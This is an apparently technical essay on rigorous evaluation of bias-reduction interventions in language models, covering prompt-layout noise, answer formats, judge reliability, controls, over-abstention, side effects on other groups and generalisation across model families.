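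| Difference-Awareness, context score | 0.85 | 0.52 to 0.97 | 0.81 |

The last column is a standard correction that the paper does not apply. With 22 layouts and five runs of each, the share averages 21/109, or 0.19, by chance when layout has no effect. The medians are well above this, but the lowest tenth of the ambiguous BBQ results are not.

These shares compare layout with decoding only, with the questions and model held fixed in each calculation. If repeat runs hardly change a score, a tiny effect of layout can account for nearly all the variance. The ranges of the scores are more useful for judging an intervention. For GLM 4.7 Flash, an open model, the ambiguous score for physical appearance varied from 0.034 to 0.120 depending on the layout. That gap of 0.086 is larger than the drop in the running example, even though the model was unchanged. The same score varied only from 0.002 to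 0.022 for GPT-5.5, but from 0.094 to 0.322 for the smallest Ministral 3 model.

Tang and colleagues also report sign flips, where a model looks biased in opposite directions under different layouts. Four of GLM 4.7 Flash's 18 BBQ scores flip. For each score, the paper lists the values furthest from zero and nearest to it. These were −0.145 and +0.005 for the model's disambiguated sexual orientation score, and +0.116 and −0.004 for its ambiguous socio-economic status score. The flips are less dramatic than they sound, because the value nearer zero is within 0.012 of it in every BBQ flip the paper lists. Dividing by such small values also produces very large ratios between layouts, such as 57-fold for one of GLM 4.7 Flash's scores. The flips do show that a model can look clearly biased in a category under one layout and show almost no bias under another.

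Layout also changed how the models ranked. In the four examples that Tang and colleagues plot, models routinely moved through the full range of positions. Gan, Dong and Li (2026) found much more stable rankings in *BiAxisBias*. They asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotyped statements, using five wordings such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" The share of statements each model endorsed varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across the wordings, but four of the five wordings ranked the models almost exactly as the pooled results did. The fifth moved some models by two places, mostly in the middle of the ranking, and GPT-OSS 20B had the lowest score under all five.

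The studies differ in ways that may explain this. Tang and colleagues changed the layout and ranked models within single categories, while Gan and colleagues changed only the wording and pooled ten categories. When Gan and colleagues instead recast the same statements as four different kinds of task, 9 of the 28 pairs of models swapped places at least once. Rankings on a broad test therefore seem able to survive rewording, though not necessarily a change of task. But the team in the running example is comparing a model with its own earlier score, so a shift of several points matters even if it leaves every ranking unchanged.

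Gan and colleagues also separated the effect of wording from variation in decoding, which many studies of prompts don't do. Across the five wordings, 17.1 per cent of the answers changed at least once. On a matched subset, 10.5 per cent of the answers changed across three different wordings, and 6.3 per cent changed across three identical requests, even at temperature 0. More than half of the apparent effect of wording therefore appeared when the wording stayed the same.

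Tang and colleagues conclude that question-and-answer tests are structurally unreliable. They propose observing conversations between two copies of a model and measuring whether a copy given a social identity yields less often in a disagreement. Each result is a difference between two conditions with the same prompt layout, so they argue that the layout's effect cancels out. It does if the layout shifts both conditions equally, but they ran all these conversations in a single layout, so their results can't show whether that is the case. The same question applies to an intervention, because a layout might raise the untreated model's score without changing the treated model's.

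### Answer formats and judges

Changing from multiple choice to open answers has larger effects. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) tested three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 360 of BBQ's gender questions. The models chose from a list, rated their agreement with a statement, or answered freely. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three on multiple choice and the least biased with open answers.

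On the rating scales, all three models scored close to zero on ambiguous questions because many strongly stereotyped and strongly counter-stereotyped ratings cancelled out, not because the models had become neutral. With open answers, the models more often declined to name anyone. Another model labelled these answers and grouped refusals, expressions of doubt and off-topic replies together as "unknown", which may have lowered the scores further.

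It is debatable whether variation across prompt formats is noise. Replacing "A, B, C" with "1, 2, 3" doesn't change the task, and almost nobody would want a fairness score to depend on it. Changing the answer format can change the task, since a rating scale lets a model agree that both the boy and the girl are bad at maths, which multiple choice rules out. Merzlyakova and colleagues treat the answer formats as capturing different aspects of bias, and if so, averaging them would hide a real difference. It is sensible to include variation across layouts and equivalent wordings in the noise floor but report each answer format separately. If measured bias falls on multiple choice but not in open answers, the abstract should claim a reduction only on multiple choice.

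Some changes of wording also shift results in a consistent direction. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, measured which pronouns six open models favoured for people with attributes such as a moustache or long hair. Some prompts asked for "the word" that came to mind and others for "the gendered pronoun". For most models, adding features typical of a bias test, such as a mention of gender or an explicit instruction, shifted about half of the probability among "he", "she" and "they", usually from "he" to "they". Averaging over many prompts that mention gender would not remove such an effect, because they all shift the result in the same direction. A team that expects its model to receive ordinary requests needs some prompts that don't resemble a test.

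Judges add their own errors whenever the answers are free text. Gan and colleagues had three models sort 8,000 explanations into five categories, from endorsing a stereotype to refusing to answer. All three models chose different categories for 672 of them. On 80 responses chosen largely for their difficulty, two human annotators agreed on only 39 of the explanations. With just two categories, biased or not, they agreed on 54 of the 64 explanations that both could classify.

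If the same judge scores answers from before and after the intervention, its constant errors cancel out of the measured change. Errors don't cancel if steering changes the style of the answers and the judge reacts to style. The team can check for this by having people label a sample of answers from both versions, without knowing which version each came from, and comparing the judge's error rates on the two.

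### Combining the sources

Independent sources of noise combine through their variances. For multiple-choice answers, with no judge, the standard error of the change is roughly

√(q² + p² / k)

where q is the paired standard error from the questions, p is the standard deviation of the drop from one layout to another, and k is the number of layouts. Decoding has no term of its own because each answer is already one random draw, so q includes it.

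To estimate p, the team has to run both versions of the model in several layouts and calculate the drop in each. Differences in scores between layouts don't matter if the drop stays the same. Suppose p is 0.03 for model A, which is about what the range for GLM 4.7 Flash implies if layout affects the treated and untreated versions independently. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a threshold that irrelevant variation would exceed only about one time in twenty.

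| | One layout | Ten layouts |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 2,000 questions | 0.062 | 0.026 |

Model A's drop of 0.07 is below the floor with 200 questions in one layout, and above it in the other three designs. If the other models were equally noisy, the drops of 0.03 on D and E would count as real changes only in the largest design, and the rises of 0.02 and 0.01 on B and C would not count in any. The instability floors and the Stanford ranges both suggest that models are not equally noisy, so the team should calculate a floor for each. The floors for these four designs leave out the correlation within templates, which would raise them all.

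The best design can use the same number of questions as a test of 2,000 in one layout. The team can divide them among the ten layouts, 200 in each, as long as every question has the same layout before and after steering. Gan and colleagues tested this kind of spreading with the number of responses fixed at 200 per model. They wanted to estimate the average over 360 prompts, which varied in task, assigned role and tone as well as wording. Using one prompt for all 200 responses gave estimates that were off by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.9 when the responses were spread at random over prompts and statements.

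A noise floor can't correct for selection. If the team tried several steering strengths and kept the one with the lowest score, that score is probably low partly by luck. The team should measure the drop again on questions it did not use to choose the strength.

### More questions do not mean more models

With 20,000 questions and a hundred layouts, the team could measure the drop for one checkpoint, model A, almost exactly. More questions, prompts and decoding seeds reduce the error in that model's score, but they don't show how the method would work on a model the team never ran, because that depends on variation between models.

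In Gan and colleagues' matched comparison, the strength of the conclusion depends on what is resampled. Rewording a request changed the answer 4.25 percentage points more often than repeating it unchanged. Resampling individual pairs of model and statement gave a 95 per cent interval of 0.97 to 7.47, which excludes zero. Resampling the eight models instead, with the same responses, gave an interval of −0.53 to 8.97. The first interval supports a claim about these eight models, but a claim about models in general needs the second, and eight models were too few to rule out an average difference of zero.

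## Reporting the effect together with controls and side effects

Even if model A's drop is too large to be noise, the steering direction may not have caused it, and the model may have become worse in ways the BBQ score doesn't measure. The team therefore has to compare its method with controls and measure more than the BBQ score.

### What to compare the intervention with

Comparing the altered model with the untouched one, on the same questions in the same layouts, shows how much the intervention changed the results but not why. To find the cause, the team also needs a sham intervention, similar to a placebo, that has the same form and size as the real one but lacks the component expected to produce the effect. For steering, the sham could be a push of equal strength in a random direction. For retraining, it could be equally long training on text unrelated to social groups, and for a prompt,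 an equally long instruction about spelling.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, used a sham of this kind. They studied cue-induced bias rather than demographic bias. Cue-induced bias is the tendency to abandon a correct answer because the prompt contains an irrelevant hint, such as "I think the answer is (C)". In five models, they computed a steering direction from the difference in average activations between prompts where the model followed the hint and prompts where it did not. Subtracting this direction restored the correct answer in 7 to 20 per cent of the cases where a hint had led the model to a wrong one. A random direction of the same length and strength restored less than 5 per cent in every model.

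A random direction is a fairly weak control, however, because activations have thousands of dimensions and a direction picked at random will usually have little to do with anything the model computes. On prompts without a hint, the random push left 99 per cent of correct answers intact, while the real push was more disruptive at the same length and left 94 to 98 per cent intact. Another experiment in the same study made a harder comparison, with the directions for other cue-induced biases. On Llama, at a higher strength, each bias's own direction restored 29.2 per cent of answers on average, the directions for other biases restored 21.9 per cent, and a random direction restored 0.8 per cent. Nearly all of the effect looks specific to the bias in question when compared with the random direction, but only about a quarter does when compared with the other biases' directions.

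Gupta and colleagues also used only one random direction for each combination of bias and dataset, which is too few to show how much results vary between random directions. A fairness team could test twenty, plus one direction that represents something real but irrelevant to the bias, such as the formality of the writing. In the mortgage study, the differences between names from the same racial group served as this kind of control.

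A plain prompt instruction is also worth including as a control, because anyone can use one with almost no effort. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to think step by step about avoiding bias raised its share of answers without the stereotype to 82.82 per cent, about the same as weight editing (82.77 per cent). Weight editing also lowered the model's score by 22.57 percentage points on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, and by 34 points on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect. But prompting was less effective than weight editing on deepseek-llm-7b-chat, where the best of four prompting methods reached 85.48 per cent and weight editing reached 93.88 per cent.

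A team that claims its method is better than a rival has to tune both with equal effort, trying the same number of settings for each on the same development questions and choosing between them by the same rule. Xu and colleagues conclude that prompting generally reduces bias more than training does, and the average for their prompting methods was higher on all six models where they tested both. But two of the four prompts named the type of bias at issue in each question, while three of the four training methods used StereoSet passages, so their effects had to transfer to BBQ. The paper lists a single set of training settings for two of these methods and mentions no search for better ones. It also measures general ability after training but not under the prompts. The result is therefore much more informative about these particular training recipes than about training in general.

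### When "unknown" is a false gain

A model that answers "unknown" to everything gets a perfect score on ambiguous BBQ questions. The table compares such a model with model A, using invented figures for the disambiguated questions.

| | Stereotyped | Counter-stereotyped | "Unknown" | Bias score | Accuracy on disambiguated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A before steering | 20% | 8% | 72% | 0.12 | 90% |
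| Model A after steering | 12% | 7% | 81% | 0.05 | 84% |
| Always answers "unknown" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

The last model also has perfect accuracy on the ambiguous questions, but it is useless whenever the text contains the answer. Its bias score for disambiguated questions is undefined, because the formula divides by the number of answers that name somebody, which is zero for this model.

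After steering, Model A named someone in 19 per cent of its answers, down from 28 per cent, and the lean towards the stereotype among those answers fell from 0.43 to 0.26. If only the rate of guessing had changed, the score would have been 0.19 × 0.43, or about 0.08. By this calculation, fewer guesses account for 0.04 of the drop and the weaker lean for 0.03. Changing the lean first gives 0.02 and 0.05 instead, so the split is only a rough guide. Naming no one is correct on ambiguous questions, but the fall from 90 to 84 per cent suggests that the model also does this more often on questions it should have answered.

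Xu and colleagues left out disambiguated questions, arguing that the extra details would distract a model from its stereotypes, so their BBQ results can't show excess caution. They do publish the share of each type of answer, from which one can calculate the last column of this table for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In self-help, the model first rewrites the question to remove bias. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable.

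| Method | Answers without the stereotype | "Unknown" | Stereotyped share of answers that name someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 24.6% | 63% |
| Self-help | 95.5% | 93.2% | 65% |
| Weight editing | 82.8% | 72.4% | 62% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 82.8% | 70.3% | 58% |
| DPO | 58.6% | 37.3% | 66% |

Self-help produced the largest gain, and all of it came from "unknown" answers. When the model named someone, it chose the stereotype about as often as before. DPO improved the headline figure by six points, but the BBQ bias score calculated from the same answers went from 0.198 to 0.201. Readers can discover this only if the paper reports all three counts.

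Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026), in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, measured how often models answer "unknown". They count this as an appropriate abstention when the question is ambiguous and as an over-abstention when the text contains the answer. They compared ten small and medium-sized models with five quantized versions of each. Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. It can change a bias score as a fairness intervention does, although it is not one. Of the 50 quantized versions, 26 gave fewer biased answers than the original model, and 20 of those 26 also over-abstained more.

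The most extreme case was SmolLM2 1.7B, where one form of quantization cut biased answers by 15.07 percentage points but raised over-abstention by 15.95 points. Since only half of BBQ's questions are disambiguated, the model newly declined to answer almost a third of the questions it should have answered. Its overall accuracy hardly moved, from 43.31 to 42.87 per cent, because it gained 11.31 points from appropriate abstentions and lost about as much on the disambiguated questions. A report therefore has to give accuracy separately for ambiguous and disambiguated questions, because overall accuracy can stay almost the same despite this problem.

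The count of 20 out of 26 includes changes of any size, including any small enough to be noise. The rate of biased answers moved in the same direction under all five prompts in only 14 of the 50 versions. The study is better evidence that false gains occur than of how common they are.

Paxton and colleagues also took questions that a model had answered with "unknown", removed that option and recorded which person the model chose. This can reveal a bias that doesn't show when the model can abstain. The test is a useful supplement, but people who use the model with the "unknown" option available would not see these forced answers.

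For open-ended answers, the team should also count refusals, statements that the text doesn't contain the answer, and off-topic replies separately. All three avoid the stereotype, but only saying that the text doesn't contain the answer helps the user.

### What happens to other groups

An intervention against one bias can change others. Chand and colleagues measured this in their "No Free Lunch" study, which covers ten models from seven families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They tested four techniques:

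- Logit steering removes the part of a model's activations that lies along a bias direction, at the second-to-last layer.
- Activation patching, as they use the term, does the same at each of the last five layers.
- BiasEdit changes some of the weights, using small helper networks trained for the purpose.
- Prompt debiasing adds an instruction and examples of neutral statements.

They aimed each technique at gender, race, religion and profession bias in turn, for a total of 160 experiments. After each experiment, they measured all four biases on StereoSet, which gave 160 evaluations of the targeted bias and 480 of the others.

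The main outcome was the ICAT score, which combines bias with basic language ability. Each StereoSet item includes an unrelated sentence, such as "Dogs have funny tails" after "My neighbor is Hispanic". The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage of items on which the model gives at least one of the two sensible continuations a higher probability than the unrelated one. With SS as the stereotype score, whose ideal value is 50,

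ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

A perfect model scores 100. According to the paper, a model that guesses at random scores 50, but the printed formula implies about 67, because two of the three sentences count as sensible.

ICAT improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6 per cent of cases (about 33 of 160) and worsened significantly in 31.5 per cent of the evaluations of other biases (about 151 of 480). Taken alone, the stereotype score for the targeted bias fell in 72.5 per cent of runs with BiasEdit, 45 per cent with prompting, 42.5 per cent with activation patching and 35 per cent with logit steering. These figures slightly overstate the success rate, because they count a fall from 48 to 40 as a success even though it moves the model further from the ideal score of 50.

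ICAT combines stereotyping (SS) and language modelling ability (LMS) in one score, so a significant fall can mean more stereotyping, worse language modelling or both. The 31.5 per cent is therefore not the share of cases in which another bias grew. ICAT can also stay the same when both components change. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 has an ICAT of 90 × 40 / 50, or 72. If an intervention halves the bias, to an SS of 55, but lowers the LMS to 80, the ICAT is still 72. A report that uses ICAT should give LMS and SS beside it.

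Chand and colleagues conclude that "every debiasing intervention comes with trade-offs". Their results make it unlikely that the harm is all noise. At the usual threshold, chance would produce about 12 significant harms in 480 evaluations, far fewer than the 151 they found, although the paper doesn't describe the test behind the individual results. Some estimates are very rough. StereoSet has only 78 religion items of the type they used, so the stereotype score moves by 1.3 points if a model's preference flips on one item.

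The cause of the harm is less certain. Chand and colleagues attribute it to entangled concepts, meaning that a model's representations of gender, race, religion and profession overlap. But they had no sham condition, so they can't rule out that any disturbance of the same size would have done similar damage. Some of their choices also made damage more likely. They calculated each bias direction from the final layer but removed it at earlier layers too, where the same concept may lie along a different direction. They adapted BiasEdit, which was designed for single sentences, to two-sentence passages. They also ran both steering techniques only at full strength. In Gupta and colleagues' study, which used a different form of steering, the best strength ranged from 0.1 to 8 depending on the model, so a single setting is unlikely to suit ten models.

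The paper's conclusion also refers to significant harm in "the majority of experimental runs". This could be true if most of the 160 experiments harmed at least one other bias, but the paper doesn't report that count, and 31.5 per cent of evaluations is not a majority. The study is strong evidence that side effects were common with four techniques at one setting each, on fairly small models, though it doesn't show that a carefully tuned method must have the same side effects. Every team therefore has a reason to measure untargeted groups.

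Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, studied the same question with training instead of steering. They used DPO to train three models on BBQ's gender questions alone, then tested them on all its categories. Combined accuracy on both types of question rose in every category and every model. Scoring the types separately gave a different result for questions about physical appearance.

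| Accuracy on physical appearance | Ambiguous, before | Ambiguous, after | Disambiguated, before | Disambiguated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.77% | 77.75% | 47.33% | 72.46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.60% | 43.26% | 67.95% | 88.20% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.07% | 85.66% | 66.88% | 75.63% |

Paraschou and colleagues interpret the lower accuracy on ambiguous questions as evidence of worsening disparities. The table is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the models became more likely to name someone whether or not the text contained the answer. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because accuracy on ambiguous questions doesn't depend on whom the model names. After training, Llama named someone in up to 56.74 per cent of its answers to these questions, so its bias score could be anywhere from −0.57 to 0.57.

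The models may also have learned the test's format. Mistral gave a usable answer to 1,471 of the 1,576 questions about physical appearance before training and to 1,575 after it. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate learning about gender from learning the format. A control that trained the models on the same number of multiple-choice questions without social groups would help separate the two. The significance values for Qwen on ambiguous questions may also be unreliable, since one is printed as 1.611 and a p-value can't exceed 1.

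Spillover can also be beneficial. In the same experiment, Llama's accuracy on ambiguous questions about race rose from 68.53 to 80.08 per cent. Xu and colleagues found that DPO on gender examples alone reduced other biases about as well as DPO on all four types of bias in StereoSet. A report should therefore give the change for every group, whether it is an improvement or a decline.

### The minimum results table

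A results table needs at least a row for each combination of model, condition and setting that the team tried, and a column for each outcome it measured. Suppose the team in the running example was targeting gender stereotypes, and the BBQ scores so far come from gender questions. The part of the table for model A could look like this, with invented figures for the new conditions and outcomes. The headings give 95 per cent margins for the change from the untouched model, including the noise from questions and layouts.

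| Model A | Gender score (±0.03) | Race score (±0.03) | "Unknown", ambiguous (±3) | Accuracy, disambiguated (±3) | General ability (±3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.12 | 0.06 | 72% | 90% | 68% |
| Random directions, average of 20 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 73% | 89% | 67% |
| Plain instruction | 0.07 | 0.05 | 80% | 88% | 68% |
| Rival method, weak | 0.10 | 0.06 | 75% | 89% | 68% |
| Rival method, medium | 0.07 | 0.06 | 79% | 87% | 67% |
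| Rival method, strong | 0.06 | 0.09 | 88% | 75% | 60% |
| Steering, weak | 0.09 | 0.07 | 76% | 88% | 68% |
| Steering, medium (chosen) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 81% | 84% | 67% |
| Steering, strong | 0.03 | 0.12 | 93% | 60% | 51% |

The chosen setting lowered the gender score by much more than random directions did, so the direction matters. Its advantage over a plain instruction was only 0.02, too small to count as an improvement. Steering also raised the race score and lowered accuracy on disambiguated questions by six points, while the instruction did neither measurably. Readers could not have known this if the team had published only the first and eighth rows of the gender column. The strong setting would have looked best on the gender score alone, even though it ruined the model.

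The table should have the same rows for models B to H, including B and C, whose scores rose. It should also list and label any runs that crashed or produced unreadable answers. Readers need to see every setting to judge how much the choice of setting made the result look better.

A large table will contain some false alarms. Comparing the chosen setting with the untouched model on five outcomes in eight models gives 40 comparisons, and about two of them would exceed their 95 per cent margins by chance. The team can limit false alarms by naming its main outcome before it runs the tests. A change within the margin does not prove that there was no harm. With only 78 items, the margin for a single stereotype score near 50 is about 11 points, so the test could easily miss a serious side effect. To claim that a group was unharmed, the team needs an interval narrow enough to exclude any harm that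 would matter.

*Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Raheem, 2026) reports failures alongside successes. It tests three methods that choose or revise words as a model writes, and its main table gives results for all three on four models in English and Urdu. The table shows that one method, which picks the best of several candidate words, made the English fairness score slightly worse on all three open models. However, the table gives no uncertainty intervals, and each score is based on only 100 prompts.

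The most successful method raised the English fairness scores by 0.34 to 0.39, but GPT-4o-mini supplied those scores after also criticising each word, scoring the revisions and helping to decide which version to keep. The method was therefore directly optimising for scores from the same model that evaluated it. Raheem acknowledges the lack of human evaluation and the use of a single judge. If a team uses a judge inside its intervention, different judges should score the results, preferably including people from the groups concerned.

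## Generalising from one model or a few

Suppose the team had stopped after model A, with a noise floor, controls and a full results table. It could report that steering lowered model A's BBQ score, and therefore that steering can have this effect. It could not claim that steering usually does, because one model gives almost no information about how common the effect is. Claiming that the method works on model G would require testing it on that model.

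A result from one model is still useful because it refutes any claim that the effect never occurs. Similarly, model B's score did not fall, which refutes the claim that the method always works. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, lists effects that appear in one model but not in another among the main threats to external validity.

### What a run of successes can rule out

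If the team draws k models at random and all of them improve, it can calculate how common failures could still be. Let p be the share of all models that would not improve. The chance that k models in a row improve is (1 − p)^k, and the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Models tested, all improved | Upper bound on the share that would not improve |
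|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

After three successes out of three, the method could still fail on more than half of all models. In the running example, model A should not count as a test of the method, because the team built the method on it. Five of the other seven models improved and two did not. The same reasoning, extended to allow for two failures, gives an upper bound of 66 per cent on the share of all models where the method fails.

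These bounds assume a random sample of models, but teams don't choose language models at random. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that even the full set of available models is not a representative sample of possible ones, because developers build models for particular research or commercial purposes. The bounds are therefore best read as the minimum uncertainty a team should acknowledge.

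Related models also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, because they share much of their design and training. If three sizes from one family always responded alike, testing all three would amount to testing one model, and the bound would be 95 per cent instead of 63. The appropriate bound usually lies between these two. The correction used earlier for questions from the same template gives a rough estimate. If the responses of k models have correlation r, the models carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. Few studies cover enough families to estimate r, so a simple alternative is to give the bound twice, once counting models and once counting families.

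### Three steering methods on many more models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) took three steering methods that their inventors had tried on only a few models and tested them on other model families. None of the three is a fairness intervention, so the study is evidence about how well steering transfers between models, not direct evidence about bias.

One of the methods, DoLa, aims to make answers more factual. At each step it compares the next-word probabilities from the model's final layer with those from an earlier layer and favours words whose probability has grown. The original study reported results only for the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on ten models from seven families, using TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The scores below are the share of questions on which the model gave the true answer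 the highest probability.

| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 |

The score rose on two models, stayed the same on five and fell on three. These are the best results from a search over DoLa's settings, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain them. DoLa assumes factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer. In the models Da Silva and colleagues plotted, correct and incorrect answers both stayed improbable until the same layer and then rose together, so comparing layers does little to separate them. More tests within the first Llama family would have made the method look better supported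 without revealing this problem.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, compress a few worked examples of a task (such as countries paired with their capitals) into a list of numbers. Researchers insert these numbers into the model's activations, and the model should then do the task without seeing the examples. Da Silva and colleagues tried both methods on 11 tasks and up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They set a threshold of 90 per cent of the accuracy achieved with real examples. With default settings, function vectors reached that threshold in only 20 per cent of the combinations of model and task. The share rose to 52 per cent when the researchers searched for the best settings for each combination. Task vectors reached the threshold in 35 per cent of combinations.

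The gap between 20 and 52 per cent matters when reporting an intervention because a method can fail on a new model if its settings don't suit that model, even though the idea behind it would work there. A team should therefore say whether it kept model A's layer and strength for models B to H or tuned them again for each. If it tuned them again, the result applies to the method with tuning included, and anyone who uses the method will have to tune it for their own model.

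Da Silva and colleagues also looked for features that would explain which models failed. They compared numbers of layers and attention heads, vocabulary sizes, activation functions and several other design choices, and found no clear pattern. The models also differed in training data and procedures, and the researchers could not test the effects of these separately. The study gives little support to the idea that a steering method will transfer between models just because their architectures are similar.

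### Fairness interventions on other models and in other contexts

Fairness research has fewer comparisons of this kind. Martra and colleagues tried their pruning method on two sizes of Llama-3.2. For each model, it finds the neurons that react most when a prompt mentions one group instead of another, and sets them to zero. They report these bias scores for BBQ's ambiguous questions about religion:

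| Neurons removed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.33% | 6.00% |
| 5 | 3.67% | 6.67% |
| 20 | not reported | 1.50% |
| 40 | 6.67% | not reported |

Removing five neurons lowered the score by 1.66 points in the smaller model and raised it by 0.67 points in the larger one. Removing twenty lowered the larger model's score by 4.50 points, while removing forty raised the smaller model's score. Someone who tested only one model with one number of neurons could have reported either a success or a failure, depending on which they chose.

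These results don't establish that the method works in small models and backfires in larger ones. Five neurons are a smaller share of the 3B model, and the paper gives no uncertainty intervals. The printed scores are consistent with a test of 600 questions, on which a rise of 0.67 points is a net change of four answers. If answers changed as often as model A's did, the standard error would be about 1.8 points, and of the changes in the table, only the fall of 4.50 points would clearly exceed the noise. The method is also prone to erratic results because it measures how strongly a neuron reacts but ignores the direction, so it can remove both neurons that strengthen a stereotype and neurons that weaken it.

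Karvonen and Marks had much more consistent results. Their steering method worked on all four open models they tried (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3). Under realistic hiring prompts, it reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually below 1. They computed the race and gender directions from short synthetic scenarios, but the method also worked on real résumés, including some where the only clue to the applicant's race was membership of a university's alumni network.

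Four successes out of four give an upper bound of 53 per cent on the failure rate, or 78 per cent if the three Gemma models count as one family. However, Gemma-2 behaved more like Mistral than like Gemma-3, so the family name is a poor guide to how these models respond to the method. A simpler version, which removed the directions completely instead of moving activations to the midpoint between groups, worked on Gemma-2 and Mistral in early trials but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The final version lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3.71 points for Gemma-3 12B and 1.11 for Gemma-3 27B, but by less than half a point for Gemma-2 and Mistral.

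Karvonen and Marks chose the final version partly because of the failure on Gemma-3, so the Gemma-3 models can't serve as fully held-out tests of the method. The results on these models still show that the same procedure can work on quite different models if researchers compute new directions for each.

A method that works in one situation may also fail in another within the same model. In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct how much to offer the seller of each of ten products, giving the seller a name typical of Black or white Americans. The model's offers to sellers with names typical of Black Americans were lower by an average of 0.59 standard deviations of the suggested prices. Ma and colleagues then removed neurons that were especially influential for these names, chosen from three different sources.

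| Source of the removed neurons | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | −0.59 |
| The same product | +0.07 |
| The other nine products | −0.20 |
| Questions about services, activities and finance | −0.37 |

Neurons from the same product nearly closed the gap, but neurons from other kinds of questions closed only slightly more than a third of it. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in context-specific forms.

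Some of the weaker effect in the two broader tests could also come from removing fewer neurons. Those tests removed only neurons that appeared in all nine lists, which leaves fewer than a single list does. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of neurons would help to separate the explanations.

Ma and colleagues also argue that the law should hold companies responsible when they deploy a model for a specific use, because they know the context and the original developer may not. One model is enough to show that a general fix can fall short, but the legal argument needs evidence from more models, because it depends on how often this happens across the models companies deploy. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the effect may vary with the model's architecture.

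### When two models share a mechanism

Many reports on interventions also make a claim about mechanism, for example that a direction in a certain layer represents gender. To check this claim in a second model, researchers must first decide what would count as the same mechanism there. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds two attention heads (components that move information between words) in layer 4 of a small model that track which adjectives belong to which noun. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no reason to expect the heads with the same numbers to do this job in a copy trained from another seed. A broader version of the finding could still hold, and Trott suggests five axes along which it might. The last column of this table applies them to steering.

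| Axis | What the models have in common | A matching claim about steering |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Some component does the same job | Removing a direction found in the same way lowers the bias score in both |
| Developmental | The component forms at a similar point in training | The direction appears after a similar amount of training text |
| Positional | The component lies at a similar depth | Steering works best about halfway through the layers of both |
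| Relational | The component interacts with others in similar ways | In both, later components of the same kind read the direction |
| Configurational | The component occupies a similar region of the space of weights or activations | The race and gender directions lie at a similar angle in both |

Trott regards a match on the functional axis as the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same. This axis also matters most for a fairness intervention, because the model's behaviour affects users regardless of where in the model it arises.

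Models that agree in one respect may not agree in another. Martra and colleagues compared three models across two languages and five demographic categories. In all 30 combinations, the average reaction to a change of demographic group, measured just before each layer's output, was strongest in the final layer. But removing the most reactive neurons had inconsistent effects on the bias scores, so the agreement about where the reaction was strongest did not extend to what those neurons do.

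Trott also suggests that the best candidates for generalisation are mechanisms that directly help predict the next word and can be defined by the word pieces a model processes, without starting from an abstract human concept. Stereotyping is such a concept, so by this criterion a "stereotype direction" is a fairly weak candidate.

### Do models trained alike behave alike?

Some researchers defend a small sample by arguing that models with similar training should behave similarly. *Efficient Interns or Senior Engineers* (2025), a study of how well language models understand the structure of Java programs, tested three sizes of model built on Qwen-2.5 and Llama 3.3. It cites scaling laws, which relate a model's size to its performance, as a reason to expect most of its trends to hold in other families. This is a reasonable argument about performance, but scaling laws don't predict what happens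 when somebody changes a model's activations, so they offer little support for generalising a steering result.

Trott's own experiment is a fairer test, because it compares models with the same training text and nearly the same design. It covers nine copies, each from a different seed, of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Trott measured how strongly their attention heads focus on the immediately preceding word, which is one of the simplest things a head can do. This behaviour appeared in all of them after roughly 2 billion word pieces of training. Its growth curves correlated at 0.99 on average between copies of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes.

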